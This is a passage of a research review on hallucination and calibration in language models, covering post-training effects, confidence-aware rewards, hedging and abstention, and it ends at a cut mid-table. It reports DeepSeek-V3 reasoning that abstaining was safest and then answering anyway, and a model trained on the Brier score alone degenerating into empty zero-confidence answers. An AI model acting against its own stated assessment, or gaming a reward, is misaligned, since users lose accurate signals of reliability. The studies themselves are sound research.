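When the imitator guesses, it gives each date a probability of 0.80/365, or about 0.0022, which is below the cut-off of about 0.0027. Its other responses are all above the cut-off, and their total probability is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80. These responses have the same total probability in the training text, so δ is zero.

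For the other four models a is 1, because they never give a response with a probability below the cut-off. The recaller's responses make up 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65 of the training text. The cautious imitator's total is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80, because it also keeps the text's abstentions on dates it has seen. The firm guesser's total is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, because the text almost never gives 1 January for the people this model guesses about.

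### What the error-free models lose

With these numbers, the error rate under Theorem 2 is at least roughly 0.20 − δ. A model that makes no errors must therefore have a δ of at least about 0.20, and the cautious imitator's δ is exactly 0.20. The tradeoff that Kalai and Vempala describe holds for generative calibration. A model with no other source for the missing dates cannot stop inventing them and still match its training text.

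The recaller loses a good deal of generative calibration without losing any confidence calibration. It is right every time it gives a date, so it is perfectly calibrated if it assigns those dates 100 per cent confidence. If a user insists on a guess about someone whose date it has not seen, it can assign the guess a confidence of 1/365, which is also accurate.

The recaller is also behaviourally calibrated at any confidence target above 1/365. The cautious imitator is not, because it declines 15 of every 100 questions despite having seen their answers. The recaller answers these, so its δ is 0.15 higher. δ therefore increases both when a model stops guessing and when it answers questions that the writers of the training text could not or did not answer.

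This makes δ a poor way to rank models. The firm guesser has a much higher δ than the imitator and makes more errors. With a penalty of one point per error, the recaller scores 75 points per 100 questions, the cautious imitator 60, the firm guesser 50, the imitator 40 despite its perfect generative calibration, and the abstainer zero.

### Models that cannot tell which dates they have seen

The recaller can separate the dates it has seen from those it has not, but real models do this imperfectly. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of the people whose dates it has seen, but also wrongly recognises 20 per cent of the others. It gives a date for everyone it recognises and abstains on the rest. Out of 100 questions, it gets 67.5 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 27.5. Its δ is about 0.40.

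This model can still have perfect confidence calibration if it states 93 per cent confidence in every date it gives. But it cannot remove its last five errors without also losing its 67.5 right answers, because it cannot distinguish the wrong dates from the right ones.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe this as the difference between calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The firm guesser would be perfectly calibrated if it said "75 per cent" every time, like Dawid's forecaster who states the average frequency of rain every day. But the guesser's confidence would not show which answers are wrong.

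A standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for none. In the studies of factual questions that Yona and colleagues reviewed, it was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25 per cent of questions wrong. To bring its error rate down to 5 per cent, the model had to discard 52 per cent of its right answers. The share discarded was still about 28 per cent at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5 per cent only at 0.95 or more.

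Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never perfectly distinguish their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Their evidence is limited, since the loss figures come from simulated data and several of the AUROC values are from old models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. But the simulation shows that a model can have well-calibrated confidence and still withhold many correct answers by abstaining.

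Errors in the training text cause a further problem, but the theorems assume there are none. A recaller trained on real text would repeat, with full confidence, any false date it had seen. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can state a widely memorised misconception confidently and repeat it consistently. In that case the model loses confidence calibration too, unless it can also judge how reliable its sources were.

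### Where confidence comes from

Researchers may estimate a model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the share of repeated samples that agree with it, or a number that the model states. These methods can give different results for the same model. The firm guesser answers 1 January every time, so its token probabilities and repeated samples both suggest certainty. If asked how sure it is, it might still correctly give 1/365.

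The imitator, by contrast, seems underconfident even though it matches its training text perfectly. When it has seen a person's date, 80 per cent of its samples give that date and the rest are abstentions. If its confidence is measured by the share of samples that give the date, it is 80 per cent confident in answers that are always right.

Token probabilities work best on multiple-choice tests, where one token can be the whole answer. For open questions, researchers can sample repeatedly and group differently worded answers that mean the same thing, as in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. However, an answer's share of the samples can still be a misleading measure of confidence. When base models reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though it was often only slightly more common than the others.

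*Express Your Doubts* argues that when a model's job is to answer correctly, the share of samples containing an answer doesn't measure the model's confidence in it. This follows from the paper's objection to Kalai and Vempala's theorem. If a model that is 70 per cent sure of an answer should give it every time, its samples will all agree and won't show how sure it is. The paper calls it a category error to treat this agreement as overconfidence.

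Its solution is to ask the model for the probability directly. The accurate answer is then 70 per cent, so a model that aims for accuracy has reason to give it. The paper concedes that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though it cites evidence that they are better than estimates from token probabilities. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* likewise found that some large models' stated confidence did not match their performance, but that training can improve its calibration.

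Another approach is to train a model so that its samples remain informative. The method in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards both correct answers and agreement between samples that tracks whether they are correct. The model does not have to state its confidence as a number. However, if 70 per cent of its samples give the same answer, a user who sees only one sample will get a less likely answer 30 per cent of the time, unless the system draws several and returns the most common.

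Giving up generative calibration can make confidence harder to measure. A developer who estimated confidence from repeated samples may need another method after post-training, and may mistake the old method's failure for a loss of confidence calibration.

### Hedged answers as a third option

The models in the table either give a date or abstain, but a model can also say "I think he was born on 22 March, but I'm not sure." Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy". How hedging affects the lower bound depends on whether a hedged wrong date counts as an error.

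Suppose the imitator adds "this is only a guess" to every date it makes up. If a grader looks only at the date, the error rate is still 0.20. Yona and colleagues propose counting only confident errors, meaning false information without an appropriate qualification, as hallucinations. Under their definition, the imitator's hallucination rate drops to zero.

Its δ also stays at zero. Each hedged date has the same probability as the plain date it replaced, about 0.0022, so it remains below the cut-off and neither a nor b changes. This does not contradict the theorem. If all 365 hedged dates count as valid responses, the correction of 2/364 in the bound becomes 367/364, which is more than 1, so the bound no longer rules out anything.

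Kalai and Vempala's 2024 measure of generative miscalibration does detect the change. The hedging imitator gives no probability to plain dates for people it has not seen, while the training text gives those dates a total of 0.20. On these questions their measure is therefore 0.20, the same as for the cautious imitator. Hedging avoids the 2025 bound only because δ uses a single cut-off.

A hedged guess at an unseen birthday is hardly more useful than an abstention, but hedges can help when a model has partial knowledge and hedges the answers it doubts. Yona and colleagues propose a standard for hedging, which they call faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a different one. A model can meet this standard without knowing which of its answers are true.

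But the firm guesser could meet it too. It would say 1 January each time the question was repeated, so it could faithfully claim to be confident about dates that are almost always wrong. Yona and colleagues would call these "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can correct. *Express Your Doubts* criticises an earlier version of the standard on similar grounds. To be accurate, a model should repeat its best guess however unsure it is, so repetition is a poor test of whether a hedge is appropriate. For someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, a hedge is more useful if it reflects the chance that the answer is right.

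In practice, models' hedges only weakly distinguish wrong answers from right ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined hedges that models added without being asked. The models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0 per cent against 40.2 per cent), but about three-quarters of wrong answers had no hedge. As a predictor of error, hedging had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance.

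People respond to well-placed hedges. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which hedges were added to exactly those turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of these turns fell from 59 to 34 per cent, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, 29 of its 42 hedges were on wrong turns. Acceptance then fell by similar amounts on wrong and correct turns, and neither change was statistically significant. The numbers are small, but they suggest that hedging, like abstention, depends on recognising doubtful answers.

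### Whether an assistant should still match its training text

For factual questions, there is little reason to keep generative calibration for its own sake. The imitator withholds some dates it has seen, only because the writers of its training text sometimes gave no answer. Matching the text can also mean repeating its mistakes. *Express Your Doubts* gives an example based on a 2022 survey of American adults, in which about 80 per cent said the Earth was round, 10 per cent said it was flat and 10 per cent were unsure. A model that matched these shares would tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. It would be better for the model to say that the Earth is round, or to describe what people believe.

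The case for matching a distribution is stronger when a request has many good responses. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that calibration should be a main goal of training, and they distinguish four kinds by what a model ought to match:

- Random choices should match the probabilities stated in the prompt.
- Confidence should match correctness.
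- The variety of a model's outputs should match a reference distribution, such as the range of stories that people write.
- A model's estimate of its own competence should match how well it actually does.

Their examples show why variety matters. Llama-2-13B-chat gave more than 60 per cent of its probability to the number 5 when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Systems that generate several solutions and choose the best one work less well if the attempts are alike. When developers train new models on the output of old ones, a lack of variety can carry over and get worse with each generation. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that successive stages of post-training make outputs less varied.

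None of this justifies guessing birthdays, which have only one right answer. Matching the training text is not always right either. People asked for a random number tend to choose 7, so a model that copied them would not choose evenly. Hu and colleagues consider the objection that perfect calibration may be undesirable because users often want one direct answer. They reply that developers still need reliable confidence estimates to decide when to show a single answer, use a search engine or ask a person to check. This is a good argument for confidence calibration, but it does not require a model to produce each answer as often as its training text does.

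A model may need to give up generative calibration only where that calibration causes hallucination. Kalai and Vempala prove a version of their bound for several types of fact at once, with a separate singleton rate and miscalibration for each type. If birthdays have a high singleton rate and book titles a low one, an error-free model has to be miscalibrated on birthdays but may need very little miscalibration on titles. The bound gives no reason to make the model's poems or stories less varied.

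Developers have a practical reason to keep a generatively calibrated model available, even if users never see its answers. If repeated samples from the base model give good confidence estimates, a developer could use them to decide when the assistant should abstain. Hu and colleagues suggest preserving the base model's abilities by merging it with the post-trained model or by having the two generate responses together.

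A model can depart from its training text selectively only if it can distinguish systematic facts, which it can work out, from arbitrary ones, which it can only make up. Kalai and Vempala suggest that language models may be able to represent this distinction, but leave open how to use it to turn a calibrated base model into a factual one.

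## What post-training does to calibration in practice

The usual evidence that post-training worsens calibration is the pair of plots that both theorem papers reprint from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the options A, B, C and D. It then grouped the options by probability and checked how often those in each group were right. The plot lies close to the diagonal before post-training but not afterwards. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, rises from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

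*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still relies on these plots, citing the GPT-4 report for the claim that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. But the plots show confidence calibration, not the generative calibration in Kalai and Vempala's tradeoff. A multiple-choice test is also poorly suited to studying hallucination, because a model that has to choose among four options can't make up an answer or decline to give one.

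The plots also don't show that GPT-4 gained anything from losing calibration. Suppose a model gives its top option a probability of 70 per cent on a set of questions and is right 70 per cent of the time. If post-training raises that probability to 97 per cent, the model still picks the same options and makes the same errors, but its confidence is now 27 points too high. Something similar may have happened to GPT-4. OpenAI found that the base and post-trained models did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions in a separate set of exams.

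OpenAI did find a gain in truthfulness on a different test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model picks true statements over appealing false ones, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The base model was only slightly better at this than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained model was much better. The test covers common misconceptions rather than facts missing from the training data. OpenAI also did not check whether its post-training data contained the test questions. The report shows a gain on one test and a loss on another, but no evidence that one caused the other.

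The size of the loss also depends on how one measures confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence levels GPT-4 stated in words were substantially better calibrated than the model's probabilities. This held even after temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Post-training had apparently not erased GPT-4's information about its own reliability.

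### Calibration over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measures a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each open question and taking the share with the most common meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70 per cent confident in Paris.

The study ran more than 650 evaluations, using two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K at school level and OpenMathInstruct-2 mostly at competition level. It tested base and post-trained versions of models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The models were asked to answer in a short phrase, in a sentence or after step-by-step reasoning.

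Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because their samples agreed more often than they were right.

Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics, with or without post-training. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident on both school and competition problems. Post-trained models that did so were underconfident on the school problems but overconfident on the competition problems, so post-training does not always lead to overconfidence.

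Most of these comparisons can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because developers usually combine several methods. One comparison comes closer, using three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

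### Why pretraining calibrates and a reward may not

The paper's explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining keeps δ small. Suppose that, for each question in a set, 70 per cent of a model's answers share one meaning, but that meaning is right for only 60 per cent of the questions. Lowering its probability to 60 per cent reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.696 to 0.673 per question, if we count only whether an answer has that meaning. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss. They assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

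An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict what it is going to answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make answers that mean Paris less likely, it has to estimate before the first word how likely it is to answer Paris. It can plausibly do this for a question about a capital city, but usually not for a multi-step mathematics problem, because the answer depends on steps it hasn't written yet.

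To test this, the researchers added a small trainable component to Qwen base models of five sizes. They trained it to predict the range of answers the model would give to a GSM8K question, using only the question. Where the component learned to predict the range well, the model was better calibrated.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same loss as pretraining, so the explanation for calibration applies to both. Reinforcement learning and DPO optimise different objectives, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after either, though it doesn't rule it out.

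A simple calculation shows why a reward for correctness can produce overconfidence. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to each question in a set. The first is right 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. If the model gives the first answer with probability s, its expected reward is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

Accuracy is highest at s = 1, when the model always gives the first answer. A calibrated model has s = 0.6 and is right 52 per cent of the time. After training, the model has s = 1 and is right 60 per cent of the time. But all its samples now agree, so its confidence over meanings is 100 per cent, which is 40 points too high.

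In this example the model trades calibration for accuracy, and its errors fall by eight percentage points. But the loss of calibration affects only the confidence that researchers measure from samples or token probabilities, and the model could still state that it is 60 per cent sure.

### Different training from the same starting point

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data and tested it on seven benchmarks. For questions with fixed options, they took confidence from the probability of the model's chosen option. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

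| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 16.3 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 13.5 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable, but calibration error fell under both methods, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. They attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy, not to any reduction in overconfidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence about how to repair calibration than about what damages it.

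Supervised fine-tuning probably worked partly because of its data. The training set included the yes-or-no questions about the model's own answers, and minimising cross-entropy on these teaches a model how often it is right. Training on ordinary example dialogues would not necessarily have the same effect. Post-trained models may also need this correction more than other models, since *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that they are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

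The repair made confidence more useful by giving developers much more control over how often a model looks things up. Xie and colleagues let the models look up documents for trivia questions whenever confidence fell below a threshold. The starting model's confidence was usually close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25 to 31 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning, the same increase in the threshold raised the share from 2 to 84 per cent.

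For models that reason before answering, it also matters when calibration is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token.

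Confidence here means how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on a few possible next tokens. This measure can show whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it can't give a calibration error because it isn't an estimated chance of being right. The table shows averages over four sets of problems. The last two columns compare a majority vote among all of a model's solutions with one among only the most confident tenth.

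| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all solutions | Vote among most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident, before it started reasoning, on problems it went on to get wrong. After reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of the four for choosing among solutions. Li and colleagues found that its right and wrong solutions looked almost the same at the start and diverged as it settled on an approach. Distillation had the opposite effect. Confidence was informative early on, but later in the reasoning the model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones.

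Supervised fine-tuning gave the best confidence signal for deciding whether to abandon a solution partway through. On one set of competition problems, stopping low-confidence attempts early raised accuracy from 19 to 27 per cent while using 30 per cent of the tokens. But the fine-tuned model's confidence was less useful before and after reasoning, which casts some doubt on the idea that cross-entropy training always keeps confidence informative. The study covers one starting model and one subject.

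Developers can also add rewards for accurate confidence both before and after reasoning, as *CALIBER* (2026) does. The researchers found that confidence estimates made before reasoning could collapse to a handful of values early in training, so they trained these estimates alone before adding the other rewards.

### A reward for truthful confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that confidence counts. The model gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the model says about its confidence. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

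reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the model maximises its expected reward by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right, and it does not have to give up accuracy to earn the reward for calibration. For an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60 per cent confidence and 0.20 if it states certainty.

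A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Some proper rules fail when combined with a reward for correctness. If the logarithmic score is subtracted from that reward, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right can expect a higher reward for giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues tested this alternative to their own reward on a toy prediction task, and the trained model gave an invalid answer nearly every time. Training with the same reward on a realistic set of questions did not have this effect.

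Training on the Brier score alone also fails. A model that Damani and colleagues trained this way ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. None of the answers were right, so its confidence was perfectly calibrated.

The main experiment trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two-thirds of the training questions had one or both of the essential paragraphs removed, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model was then tested on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present and on six other question sets.

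| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was close to 100 per cent for almost every answer, so its calibration error on HotpotQA equalled its error rate, 37 per cent. This was lower than the base model's calibration error only because accuracy had risen. On the other question sets, accuracy barely changed and calibration error went up. This kind of training can therefore seem to help or hurt calibration, depending on the test questions.

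The base model's stated confidence was already very poorly calibrated before post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models were well calibrated when confidence was measured by how often their samples agreed, but this evidently doesn't mean that they can state their confidence accurately. Post-training may therefore have little calibration to damage in stated confidence.

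A model's errors and its confidence can also change separately. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge the answers of the model trained on correctness alone. Using the second model's estimates as the confidence scores reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 points to 7 without changing any answers.

Compared with training on correctness alone, the new reward reduced calibration error in some cases and increased it in others. With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, calibration error on HotpotQA was 23 points, compared with 36 after training on correctness alone. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the Qwen2.5 model trained with the Brier score got 91 per cent of questions right but had a calibration error of 30 points. The model trained on correctness alone had an error of 9 points, because it was usually almost certain of its answers and the test was easy enough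 that most of them were right.

On SimpleQA, calibration improved while accuracy barely changed. The model trained on correctness alone got 87.6 per cent of the questions wrong, and the model also trained on the Brier score got 87.9 per cent wrong, but calibration error fell from 88 points to 34. One question asked who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018, and the correct answer was Annick Bricaud. The model trained on correctness alone named Laurence C. Smith with 100 per cent confidence, while the model also trained on the Brier score named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25 per cent confidence. The lower confidence gives a user some warning that the answer may be wrong.

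### Rewarding agreement only when answers are right

Training can also improve confidence measured from repeated samples. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* samples eight answers to each training question and adds a second reward to the usual one for correctness. For a right answer, the added reward is the fraction of the other seven answers that agree with it, and for a wrong answer, it is the fraction that disagree.

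Suppose three of the eight answers are right and five are wrong. Each right answer agrees with two of the other seven and earns an extra 2/7. If the five wrong answers are all the same, each disagrees only with the three right ones and earns 3/7. If they are all different, each earns the full 1. Training therefore discourages the model from repeating a mistake, which would make it look confident in a wrong answer.

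This reward needs the correctness term for much the same reason as the Brier score does. When the researchers trained Llama on the agreement reward alone, accuracy fell to about 3 per cent, because varied wrong answers score well under that reward.

They started from three models already post-trained to follow instructions and trained them on HotpotQA questions without the accompanying paragraphs. The table averages results over four sets of questions. Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error in percentage points.

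| Starting model | Before further training | Correctness reward | Correctness and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42%, 17 | 45%, 19 | 43%, 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33%, 26 | 34%, 26 | 33%, 11 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 43%, 20 | 44%, 21 | 44%, 13 |

The correctness reward alone hardly changed average calibration error. Adding the agreement reward lowered it by 6 to 15 points, and accuracy stayed within two points of the correctness-only result. When the researchers retrained the models with Damani and colleagues' method, average calibration error was 16 to 20 points, compared with 3 points in the original experiment, so the original result may depend on the set-up.

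The agreement reward doesn't discourage guessing about facts that are missing from the training data. A model that doesn't know a birthday gets a higher reward for giving eight different dates than for repeating one. Anyone who draws several samples can then see that the model is uncertain, but almost every date is still wrong.

### Errors and calibration in the same models

Three of these studies report accuracy and calibration for the same models on TriviaQA, without giving the models documents to consult. If we count every answer that isn't correct as an error, we can see whether errors and confidence calibration change together. The table rounds to whole numbers. The studies measured confidence in different ways, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

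| Study | Further training | Wrong answers | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Correctness reward | 42% → 38% | 37 → 38 |
| Damani and colleagues | Correctness minus Brier score | 42% → 39% | 37 → 6 |
| Xie and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | 46% → 47% | 26 → 5 |
| Xie and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 46% → 46% | 26 → 19 |
| Xie and colleagues | DPO | 46% → 47% | 26 → 17 |
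| *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, average of three models | Correctness reward | 38% → 38% | 12 → 13 |
| *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, average of three models | Correctness and agreement | 38% → 39% | 12 → 8 |

Calibration error fell by as much as 31 points while the share of wrong answers changed by no more than four. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model improved in accuracy by 22 percentage points while its calibration error fell by 50, so reducing errors does not always worsen confidence calibration. The methods that target calibration may lower accuracy by a point or so compared with training on correctness alone, but differences that small are within the margin of error in Damani and colleagues' tests.

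Calibration seems to depend more on the training objective than on post-training itself. The damage was clearest in the DPO version of Mistral-7B and in the model that Damani and colleagues trained on correctness alone, when they tested it on unfamiliar questions. Neither objective penalises overconfidence. Supervised fine-tuning did little harm in the Mistral comparison and repaired calibration in Xie and colleagues' experiment, and rewards that include confidence or agreement improved it in most tests. This fits the explanation in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that training damages calibration because developers generally don't measure it.

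None of these experiments tests Kalai and Vempala's claim, because none measured generative miscalibration. They also give little evidence about abstention, since the models mostly had to answer every question. A direct test would need a model with known training data, so that researchers could tell which facts it had seen. The researchers would estimate δ and the hallucination rate before and after post-training, and ideally measure confidence calibration on the same questions.

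## Whether models can learn when to abstain

Abstention prevents hallucination only if a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong and then withholds them. A model may fail to detect a likely error, or it may detect one and answer anyway.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) describe a model that answered despite expressing doubt. They told DeepSeek-V3 that it would lose five points for a wrong answer and asked it an ambiguous question about two people's salaries. In its reasoning, the model noted the ambiguity and the penalty, and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest response. It then answered 99,076.92, which was wrong.

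### What a model can know about its own errors

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without reasoning first. The researchers left some topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of training and used them for testing.

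A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its consistency measures how far its probabilities concentrate on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 97 per cent if that option is right and 1 per cent if it is wrong.

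Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the test questions was 0.73. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the trained estimates came from a small component added to each model rather than from its stated confidence.

Whether the trained confidence tracked consistency or accuracy more closely depended on the questions. For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, it correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, it correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' confidence switched to tracking consistency.

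Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from experience how well it does on a familiar type of question, much as an outside observer could. On other questions, it can rely only on its own probabilities. Training text contains errors, and a model can assign a false claim as high a probability as a true one.

Abstention misses confident, consistent errors. If a model picks the same wrong option almost every time, it predicts that it will be right, and its answer passes even a high confidence threshold. Qwen3.5-9B greatly overestimated its accuracy on many medical questions that it almost always got wrong. A stricter threshold would remove correct answers with lower confidence before it removed these errors.

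The same could happen with facts missing from the training data. If post-training makes a model always give the same guess, such as 1 January for every unknown birthday, its guesses could become harder to detect, although Yax and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether open models act on a scoring rule given in the prompt. The main experiments used 12 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three stages of post-training in four open projects. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, a set of factual questions about famous and obscure subjects.

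Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned one point, an abstention earned t points and a wrong answer earned nothing. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. The same threshold applies when a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero. Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." to some prompts. The table shows the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

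| Models | Extra line | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | No | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Average of the 12 | Yes | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | No | 9 | 66 | 67 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Yes | 57 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

Adding the extra line had a large effect, while changing the threshold had almost none. Abstention rates already above 90 per cent had little room to rise, but Qwen3-14B's rate had plenty of room and also hardly changed. Without the extra line, the 12 models also made inconsistent decisions on an average of 13.5 per cent of questions, declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. A model that followed the rule using a fixed estimate of its chance of being right would never do this.

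To separate self-knowledge from decision-making, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. The 12 models averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Some models also weighed their own estimate, so the test is less clear for them. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but the table shows that it barely used the threshold when it had to judge its own answers.

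Moon got better results by applying the threshold outside the model. Each model answered every question and then judged whether its answer was true. A program converted this judgement into a probability, using a formula fitted to questions with known answers, and kept the answer only if the probability exceeded t. At t = 0.5, it kept 46 per cent of answers, and 71 per cent of those were right. At t = 0.75, it kept 17 per cent, of which 82 per cent were right, and at t = 0.9, it kept 4 per cent, of which 89 per cent were right. But when Moon fitted the formula to TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the score at t = 0.75 was worse than if the model had abstained on every question. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that a model's ability to judge its own accuracy does not extend far beyond familiar questions.

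Penalties can also fail to make larger models abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models of 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with penalties of up to 100 points per error. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the models abstained, although between 6 and 36 per cent of their answers were wrong. On harder, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5 per cent with no penalty to 21 per cent with a penalty of 100.

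### Prompts that reward abstention

A prompt can still reduce errors even if the model doesn't follow the threshold exactly. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used a prompt that asks for a confidence score, announces payoffs and lists five principles, one of which is not to make assumptions without evidence. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. If q is the chance of being right, answering is better when

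q − (1 − q) > 0.4, or q > 0.7

The table compares this prompt with a plain question and with simple permission to respond "I don't know", using PopQA.

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
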